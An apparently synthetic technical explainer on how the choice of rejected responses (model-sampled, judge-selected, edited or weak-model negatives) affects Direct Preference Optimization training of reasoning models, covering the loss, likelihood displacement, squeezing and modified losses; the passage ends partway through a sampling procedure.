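# Choosing rejected responses when training reasoning models with Direct Preference Optimization

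## Preference pairs and the sources of wrong answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the chosen response relatively more likely and the rejected response relatively less likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to fit models to human preferences, and tested it on sentiment control, summaries and dialogue. Developers have since used it to train models that solve mathematics and science problems step by step. For these problems, the rejected response is usually a wrong solution. Developers can easily get wrong solutions by sampling from the model being trained, constructing them deliberately, or using a weaker model. Researchers disagree about which to use. Some favour rejected solutions that are almost right, while others favour a wide gap in quality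 between the chosen and rejected solutions.

### From imitation to preference

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. To train one, developers start with a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a large amount of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which takes problems with good worked solutions and raises the probability of each token in those solutions. SFT trains the model to imitate correct solutions, and it can continue for a long time without including any mistakes labeled as mistakes.

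Reinforcement learning (RL) trains on the model's wrong solutions as well as its correct ones. If a problem has a known answer, an outcome checker (a program that marks a solution right or wrong by its final answer alone) can score the model's solutions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of solutions to the same problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The wrong solutions come from the current or a recent version of the model, and the developer has little control over them beyond choosing the problems.

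DPO also learns from wrong answers, but it takes them from a fixed set of pairs assembled before training. The model generates no new answers during training, so DPO needs little compute, and everything the model learns at this stage comes from the pairs. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert describes several variants of the DPO loss and then remarks that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

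### The loss

DPO began as a shortcut. The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model $r(x,y)$ to human comparisons, then uses RL to maximise that reward while penalising drift from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures the drift. This problem has an exact solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Solving that for the reward gives

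$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless to compute in practice. Fortunately it depends only on the prompt. Rafailov's group assumed the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs neither a reward model nor RL:

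$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
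- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, meaning the model in training with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same quantity under the reference model, a frozen copy that serves as the yardstick for change. It is normally the SFT model, so policy and reference start out identical.
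- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference.

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets it move further away. At the first step both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, however good or bad its answers are. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta=1$ the loss falls to 0.22, and the pair has much less effect on training than it did at first. With $\beta=0.1$ the loss is still 0.63, and the pair has almost as much effect as before.

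The formula has no term for correctness. Whichever response fills the $y_r$ slot counts as rejected, and the gradient lowers its log-probability and raises the chosen response's, even if the rejected response is correct. In the original pipeline, the SFT model wrote both responses and a human labeller picked the better one. Such data are on-policy at the start of training because they come from the model being trained. Data from any other source are off-policy. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fitting the reference model to the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

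### Where DPO stands now

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and RL as the three key paradigms of modern post-training. Open reasoning models often go through them in that order. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of fully open models, puts DPO between SFT and RL, with a large model's solutions as chosen responses and a far smaller model's as rejected. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. The model's average score on twelve benchmarks rose from 71.6 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO and 73.2 after RL.

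These are not independent pieces of evidence for the recipe, because Instella-MoE trained on the Olmo 3 team's preference pairs. Its first DPO run also left it less accurate than the SFT model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the model's sub-networks. With these mechanisms on, DPO changed the top-ranked sub-network for 54% of tokens, compared with 5% when they were off. After the developers switched them off, DPO began to help.

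Many developers skip the DPO stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed directly by RL. Lambert, who used DPO in Olmo 3, thinks it gives a solid model but not the best one. He guesses that DPO helps most when a model's training data comes from many different teachers, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models.

### One problem, five rejected answers

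Here is an example problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 45 rolls, and packs the rest into bags of 3. How many bags does she fill?

| Response | Text | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen: a correct solution | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 27 left. 27 ÷ 3 = 9 bags. | 9 |
| Rejected: a garbled answer | Rolls 12 12 tray of the 45 bags bags 6. | 6, if anything |
| Rejected: a typical failure of the model itself | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 ÷ 3 = 24 bags. | 24 |
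| Rejected: a failure picked by a judge | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 27 left. 27 − 3 = 24 bags. | 24 |
| Rejected: the correct solution with one altered step | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 = 33 left. 33 ÷ 3 = 11 bags. | 11 |
| Rejected: a weak model's attempt | 6 + 12 = 18 rolls. 45 − 18 = 27 left. 27 ÷ 3 = 9 bags. | 9 |

The garbled answer is included as a limiting case. Of the rejected answers, it has the widest quality gap from the chosen response on any sensible measure, and a model that has just finished SFT would almost never write it.

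A developer can use one of the model's own mistakes as the rejected response by sampling several solutions from the model and keeping one whose final answer fails the outcome checker. This is called a rejection-sampled negative ("negative" is the usual short word for a rejected response). In the baker problem, the model's wrong solution leaves out the 45 rolls that the baker sold. This method requires some sampling and a known answer, and it produces a mistake that the model actually makes.

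A hard problem may yield a dozen failures, from which one must be chosen as the rejected response. The outcome checker can't help with this choice because it checks only the final answer, and forgetting the sale and botching the final division both give 24 bags. A judge that reads the steps can tell the two solutions apart, since the first goes wrong at the second step and the other only at the last operation. The judge may be a language model, a reward model or a verifier, and a failure chosen by its score is called a judge-selected negative. The table shows the failure picked by a judge instructed to choose the most nearly correct one. A different instruction would produce a different pick.

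The altered copy is a synthetic negative, a wrong solution that someone produced on purpose. Here the editor replaced 27 with 33, imitating the common mistake of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and carried the error through the rest of the solution. The method is attractive because the developer knows exactly where the error is, but the model being trained might never make that error.

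The weak model's attempt is nonsense from its first step, yet it reaches the correct answer, 9. This example is contrived, but the same thing can happen in practice. Answers from weak models usually aren't checked before being used as negatives, so some rejected responses will have correct answers, by luck or otherwise. An outcome checker would have passed this one, but DPO would still train the model against it. Perhaps that is fine, since the reasoning is bad.

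The term "rejection sampling" regularly causes confusion. It refers to the whole procedure of sampling many solutions and filtering them, and most writers who use it are interested in the solutions that are kept. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for instance, describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on an SFT set built by rejection-sampling the model's best outputs. A rejection-sampled negative, however, is one of the solutions that the procedure discards.

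### Hard negatives

A hard negative here is a wrong solution that closely resembles a correct one. The altered copy clearly fits this definition. The term comes from two earlier uses with slightly different meanings.

The older idea, the near miss, comes from Patrick Winston's 1970 *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, which describes programs that learn concepts from scenes of toy blocks. A near miss is a scene that fails to be an instance of the concept because of a single difference. If the program is given an arch and then the same blocks with the two uprights touching, the only difference is the gap, so it can learn that an arch needs one. A scene that differs from an arch in ten ways teaches much less, since any of the ten might be the reason it isn't an arch. In the baker example, 33 in place of 27 isolates the faulty step, but the garbled answer doesn't.

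The other precursor is hard negative mining, from computer vision. An object detector examines many image regions, and nearly all of them are background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) gives ratios as extreme as 100,000 background regions to one object, and credits the standard remedy to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the mid-1990s. They trained a detector, collected the background regions it mistook for faces, added those to the training set and trained again. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues gave a precise definition in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*. An example is hard if the current model misclassifies it, or classifies it correctly by less than a set margin.

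A near miss closely resembles the correct solution, while a mined negative is a wrong solution that the current model mistakes for correct. A response can be one without being the other. If the model leaves out the baker's sale one time in three and never makes subtraction errors, then 24 bags is the hard case in the vision researchers' sense, even though 11 bags looks more like the right solution. Much confusion about "hard" negatives in DPO comes from this difference, so comparing results across studies requires first checking how each one measures resemblance.

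Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, applied both ideas to language models. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong ones, then picked the option with the largest difference in log-likelihood between the two copies. Training the second copy on wrong options from the same question worked best, with 81% accuracy against 66% for ordinary SFT. Oddly, training it on unrelated text also raised accuracy, to about 70%. These results are encouraging for near misses, but they come from multiple-choice questions with very short answers and a training method other than DPO, so they don't settle much about solutions that run to thousands of tokens.

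### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in the experiments on rejected responses:

- GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, much like the baker's.
- MATH collects problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers. One problem is worth over three points, so the Olmo 3 team samples 32 attempts at each.
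- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

Frontier models have outgrown GSM8K and MATH, and even small open models now get about 95% on the latter. Older experiments with weaker models still had room to move on both. The scores by stage, as each team reported them for its own model, show where the room is now:

| Model and benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
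|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| Instella-MoE, MATH | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Instella-MoE, AIME 2025 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Instella-MoE, GPQA | 59.4 | 62.7 | 61.2 |

In one evaluation, Olmo 3's MATH score fell by two points at the DPO stage, but it rose from 94.7 to 95.5 when Liu and colleagues ran the checkpoints through their own evaluation. When scores are this high, a two-point difference between training methods may only reflect different test set-ups.

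## What DPO learns from a rejected response

The DPO loss compares only the probabilities of two whole responses, so what the model learns from a rejected solution depends on which tokens the two responses share and how likely each response was before training. Training can go wrong when the responses are very similar, because lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the correct one. It can also go wrong when the rejected response is already very unlikely, because lowering its probability further can shift probability to whatever the model already favoured.

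### The gradient

For a single pair, let $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ be the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses since training began:

$$\Delta_c=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)},\qquad \Delta_r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

The margin is $M=\beta(\Delta_c-\Delta_r)$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(M)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(M)$ with respect to $M$ is $-\sigma(-M)$. The reference model never changes, so only the policy's terms contribute to the gradient of $M$, and the chain rule gives

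$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,(g_r-g_c)$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, towards $g_c$ and away from $g_r$. The two responses' gradients have equal multipliers and opposite signs. The factor $\sigma(-M)$ is the weight of the pair, where $M$ is the margin. At the start $M=0$, so every pair has a weight of one half, whether its rejected response is garbled or a mistake that the model often makes. The weight shrinks as the model separates the two responses, to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. If the margin turns negative, the weight rises above one half.

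The fading weight can help a model keep its ability to follow instructions. In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) took maths problems that the open model Qwen3-8B had got wrong and asked a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to correct each failed solution with as few edits as possible. They kept about 4,000 pairs, with the corrected solution as chosen and the original failure as rejected. SFT on the corrected solutions lowered Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 83.0 to 80.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 84.7. SFT keeps training at full strength on solutions that the model already reproduces well, whereas DPO nearly stops once the margin is large. Training with DPO's reward formula but no rejected responses also preserved the IFEval score, so the protection seems to come from the formula and not from the rejected responses.

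### Token by token

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is a sum over tokens too. Take the baker's correct solution and the copy with one altered step. Both begin "6 × 12 = 72 rolls. 72 − 45 =", after which one continues with 27 and the other with 33. Every token in the identical opening contributes the same gradient twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel exactly. DPO gives the model no direct credit or blame for the multiplication. (The opening's probability can still shift a little as a side effect of updates elsewhere, because all tokens share the model's weights.)

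At the first token where the two responses differ, the context before it is still identical. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. The gradient of token $k$'s log-probability with respect to the logits is $e_k-p$, where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ is the vector of current probabilities. Both responses have the same $p$ here, so subtracting the rejected token's gradient from the chosen token's cancels it and leaves $e_{27}-e_{33}$. As a developer would want from a near miss, the update raises the logit of 27, lowers that of 33 by the same amount and leaves all the others unchanged.

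After the first difference between the two responses, their effects on the model no longer cancel exactly, even where the wording is the same. The word "left" follows 27 in the chosen response and 33 in the rejected one. Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 95% after 27 but 80% after 33, because the wrong number has made the continuation less certain. The chosen response then pushes the logit of "left" up by 0.05, and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.20. The two contexts are so similar that both pushes change nearly the same weights, and together they make "left" less likely after 27 as well.

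Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked this out for two responses that differ in one token somewhere in the middle. Let $p_c(v)$ and $p_r(v)$ be the probabilities of token $v$ at the same position in the chosen and rejected responses. For a shared token $t$ after the difference, the change in its log-probability in the chosen response is proportional to

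$$(1-p_c(t))\,(p_r(t)-p_c(t))-\sum_{v\neq t}p_c(v)\,(p_r(v)-p_c(v))$$

If the model predicts $t$ better in the correct context and every other token worse, neither part can be positive. The differing token gains probability, but each shared token after it loses some, and if the shared ending is long enough, these losses can outweigh the gain. The analysis treats the model as a simple table of logits, but a small experiment supports it. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were only "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both ended in "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement".

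### How the loss can improve while the solution gets less likely

Take a pair with $\beta=0.1$. During training the chosen response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected response's falls by 12. The margin is $0.1\times(-2+12)=1.0$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.0)=0.313$, down from 0.693. By the loss, training is going well. But the correct solution is now about seven times less likely than it was. The loss is the same for any pair of changes that differ by 10:

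| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| 0 | −10 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| −2 | −12 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

At this point the pair still has a weight of 0.27, so DPO keeps widening the margin between the two responses. With $\beta=1$, the weight would be about 0.00005 and DPO would have almost stopped.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement", where the chosen responses become less likely even though the loss decreases. The effect is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO driving the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero.

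The effect of displacement depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the baker example, a shift towards "12 × 6 = 72 rolls" would be harmless, since a correct solution has many wordings and the pair contains only one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that maths is still a bad setting for displacement, because few possible responses are correct, and cites four papers in which DPO lowered performance on maths and reasoning. The harm isn't inevitable, since the DPO stages of Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE raised scores on AIME. But a developer who watches only the loss or the margin can't tell benign displacement from catastrophic displacement.

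### Responses that are too similar

The oldest explanation for why the chosen response loses probability during DPO is that the two responses in a pair are nearly identical. Yuan and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues observed this drop in 2024 when the edit distance within each pair was small, meaning that few insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one response into the other. Pal's group proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive, which penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability.

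Yuan and colleagues replaced edit distance with a condition on gradients. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ again be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small update,

$$\text{change in }\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2-\langle g_c,g_r\rangle\big)$$

$$\text{change in }\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_c,g_r\rangle-\|g_r\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the step size times $\beta$ times the pair's weight. The chosen response falls when the inner product $\langle g_c,g_r\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. An inner product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected one to be longer. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 1.5 and the cosine is 0.8. The inner product is 1.2, so the chosen response changes by $-0.2C$ and the rejected one by $-1.05C$. Both fall and the margin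 grows.

Maths solutions seem to meet both requirements. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured these gradients on MATH, film reviews and a dataset of chat responses. The gradients from correct and wrong solutions on MATH opposed each other far more strongly than the corresponding gradients on the other two datasets, as happens when both solutions share steps and symbols. The wrong solutions' gradients were also consistently larger.

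Computing two full gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector that the network computes from the text so far and uses to predict the next token. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

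$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\|H_c\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition but uses embeddings instead of gradients. Computing it takes only one pass of the model over the data. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement.

To test it, Razin and colleagues took two general preference datasets and three models of up to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the pairs by score, took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group. On the UltraFeedback dataset, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The probability of the chosen responses fell a lot in the highest-scoring groups and rose somewhat in the lowest-scoring ones. Ranking by edit distance did not predict displacement. That counts against edit distance as a general guide,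 but most UltraFeedback pairs are two separately written answers, so the experiment has little bearing on near-copies such as the baker's altered solution.

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using its own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and the rejected response were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop, and raised refusals more than adding a likelihood term for the chosen response did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again beyond that, so the filter had to discard most of the data. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals. A maths pair built with an outcome checker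 is more like these mixed pairs, since it normally has one right answer and one wrong one.

Researchers disagree about whether displacement needs many pairs, but their results are compatible. A single pair is enough if training continues for long enough, and related pairs cause displacement sooner. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair, and the probability of the chosen response rose while that of the rejected one fell, as intended. When they took one step on a whole dataset, the probabilities of many chosen responses fell, which they attribute to related meanings among the responses. Razin and colleagues found displacement with a single prompt and one-word responses, but they trained for many steps and reported the largest fall during training. In one case they trained the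 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 while that of "Yes" rose.

### Responses that are too unlikely

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found a different problem with rejected responses that look nothing like a correct solution, which they call the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a token's probability, most of the lost probability goes to the token that was already the most likely, and the other alternatives can lose probability too.

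This follows from the same logit gradient. Pushing down token $k$ changes the logits in proportion to $p-e_k$, so every other token's logit rises by an amount proportional to its current probability. Suppose the weak model's attempt on the baker's problem has reached "6 + 12 = 18 rolls." and the model in training gives three possible next words the probabilities below. The word "Wait" would begin a correction. The last two columns show the result of one step of size 1 against the word in the heading:

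| Next word | Before | After rejecting "45" | After rejecting "Then" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Then | 90% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| Wait | 9% | 4.3% | 10.7% |
| 45 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Rejecting the unlikely "45" more than halves the probability of "Wait", even though "Wait" is not rejected in any pair. Both alternatives become more likely when the likely "Then" is rejected instead. At the first token where the two responses differ, the chosen response's gradient cancels the term that causes the squeeze. At later positions in the rejected response, the contexts differ, so the chosen response can offset that term only if it contains a similar context.

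Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on chat data with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. All the kinds of response they tracked became less likely, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). They suggest that some models repeat the same phrases after DPO because probability shifts to the most likely tokens, which aren't necessarily good ones.

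*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that already unlikely responses lose a disproportionate amount of probability in a model with 410 million parameters. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read both images and text, attributes the squeeze to "easy negatives". The loss on a pair with an easy negative is small, but the gradient from the rejected response stays large.

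Ren and Sutherland's counterintuitive remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. ChatGPT, acting as a judge, preferred the resulting model to the ordinary one 47% of the time before DPO and 69% of the time after four epochs of DPO. For maths, this would mean first teaching the model to imitate wrong solutions, which their experiments don't test. Sampling the rejected responses from the model itself achieves much the same thing without the extra SFT.

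The last column of the table also shows that DPO barely changes the probability of a confident mistake. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) measured this on tokens that trigger a failure in a maths solution. Where three small models had given such tokens an average probability of 99.9%, DPO training aimed at the triggers changed that average by at most 0.24 percentage points. DPO did reduce the triggers that the models had been unsure about. It may therefore do least to correct the mistakes that a model makes with confidence, which are the hardest ones in the vision researchers' sense.

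### The pull of the rejected term

The DPO gradient multiplies the log-probability gradients of the chosen and rejected responses by the same number, but the rejected response has more influence, partly because its log-probability can change more. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a correct solution that starts at −20 can gain at most 20, while a rejected one can fall indefinitely.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the loss reaches its minimum when the rejected response's probability goes to zero, almost regardless of the chosen response's probability. They also show that the loss's gradient with respect to each probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, a small change in the rejected one affects the loss four times as much. This overstates the case somewhat, because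 training adjusts weights rather than probabilities, and the gradient with respect to any single logit never exceeds 1. Their training curves are better evidence. In a model with half a billion parameters, both responses became less probable, the rejected one more steeply, though training for 100 epochs on 1% of a dataset is extreme.

Lin and Han saw something similar on maths. Late in DPO training on their minimally edited pairs, the likelihood of the chosen solutions stopped rising while that of the rejected ones fell sharply. The model's average on six maths benchmarks hardly moved, from 46.8 to 46.9. Plain SFT on the corrected solutions reached 50.5, so the data was useful but DPO made little use of it. Discarding the rejected responses doesn't fully solve the problem, because the two solutions in a pair share so many tokens that training on the corrected ones alone also made the original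 failures more likely.

### Changing the loss

One group of remedies protects the chosen response directly. The simplest adds the SFT loss on it, as Pang and colleagues did in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

The multiplier on the chosen gradient becomes $\beta\sigma(-M)+\alpha$. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the added part is twenty times the DPO part at the start, and the ratio grows as the pair loses weight. Cho and colleagues object that this is close to ordinary SFT, and in their run it pushed the chosen responses towards certainty and far from the reference model. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its starting probability:

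$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(M-\lambda\max(0,-\beta\Delta_c)\big)$$

Another approach limits what the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_r\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta_c-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

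The mixture never drops below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, however far the rejected response's probability falls. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, then $\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\geq(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the correct solution in such a pair can lose at most half its reference probability. The guarantee covers only pairs that meet this condition, and in a large dataset the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

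Lin and Han instead give each response its own target:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_c)-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_r)$$

A large fall in the rejected response no longer reduces the weight on the chosen one. Applying all these losses to the earlier case, where the chosen response fell by 2 and the rejected one by 12, shows how they differ:

| Loss, with β = 0.1 | Change in loss from the start |
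|---|---|
| DPO | −0.38 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 1 | +1.62 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.00 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | +0.07 |
| Separate targets | −0.32 |

With separate targets, this outcome still counts as an improvement. But the weight on the chosen response has risen from 0.50 to 0.55 and the weight on the rejected one has dropped to 0.23, whereas DPO has cut both to 0.27.

On Lin and Han's pairs, separate targets raised the maths average to 51.5, compared with 46.9 for DPO. A variant that subtracts a running average of all the rewards from each reward reached 52.1. Both clearly beat DPO on the same data, but the variant doesn't quite fit their explanation, because if every response lost the same amount of probability, the average would fall too and the loss wouldn't change. Close pairs also did better than distant ones under the variant loss. With 2,000 pairs, minimally corrected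 solutions gave 49.0, and solutions that Gemini wrote from scratch gave 44.1. These two sets differ in who wrote the chosen responses as well as in how close they are to the rejected ones, but the comparison suggests that similarity is a much smaller problem when the loss depends on more than the margin.

The evidence on the other remedies is mixed:

| Study, model and test | Before | DPO | With likelihood term | DPO-Positive |
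|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base, seven maths tests | 38.8 | 47.9 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| Oh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, same tests | 43.6 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 47.2 |
| Oh and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, same tests | 29.6 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 25.0 |
| Cho and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | not given | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.0 |

Bounded-DPO scored 30.0 in Cho and colleagues' comparison, but they ran each configuration only once. Oh and colleagues' method had the highest average scores in their tests, with 51.8, 49.4 and 30.9 on the three models. It trains on right and wrong solutions separately instead of in pairs, and if a wrong solution's probability is on course to fall, it trains less strongly against that solution in advance.

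The likelihood term helped more clearly in *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to reason more briefly by preferring short correct solutions to longer ones, some of which were also correct. Plain DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses and cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 51.3%. Training on the same data with the likelihood term gave 55.8%. Together, these results suggest that the term helps where DPO does harm but can hinder training where DPO already works, as it did for Qwen3-4B-Base. I would not add it by default.

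### The risk with each kind of negative

Displacement is most likely when the rejected response is a correct solution edited to contain an error. The worst design puts the error early and leaves the rest almost unchanged, because many shared tokens then follow the difference. If the error is near the end, most of the solution comes before it and cancels in the DPO loss. Methods that compare single steps, such as Step-DPO, leave out the text after the error.

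Rejection-sampled negatives carry little risk of squeezing, because the model being trained wrote them and so gives them a reasonable probability. The risk is higher for negatives sampled from a much earlier version of the model. Rejection-sampled negatives can still cause displacement when the failed attempt matches the correct solution until near the end. When Oh and colleagues used DPO to train models on solutions sampled from the models themselves, one model improved a lot and another hardly at all.

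When a judge selects the rejected response, the risk depends on the judge's instructions. Displacement is more likely if the judge picks the failure that is closest to correct. Picking the worst failure reduces overlap with the chosen response but favours odd responses. However, if the candidates are the model's own samples, even the worst is seldom as improbable under the model as text from elsewhere.

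The main risk of using a weak model's responses as negatives is squeezing. The baker's weak attempt departs from the correct solution at its second symbol, so almost no terms cancel in the DPO loss, and a strong model may give the rest of the attempt a very low probability. But a smaller model from the same family, trained on much the same text, may write wrong solutions that the larger model could easily have written. You can tell which case applies by running the reference model over the rejected responses once before training and checking their log-probabilities.

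## Sampling rejected responses from the model itself

Rejected responses sampled from the model contain mistakes that it actually makes, and labeling them takes almost no effort when an answer key is available. Their main weaknesses come from the outcome checker, which evaluates only the final answer.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer has a few thousand problems with known answers and a model that has finished SFT. One round goes like this:

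1. Sample $N$ solutions to each problem from the current model. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, must be high enough for the solutions to differ.
2. Extract each final answer and compare it with the key.
3. Discard duplicates, along with solutions that hit the length limit. An unfinished solution fails the check even if its reasoning was sound.
4. Pair right solutions with wrong ones, up to a cap of $K$ pairs per problem.
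5. Train with DPO, using the current model as the reference.
6. Replace the current model with the new one and start again.

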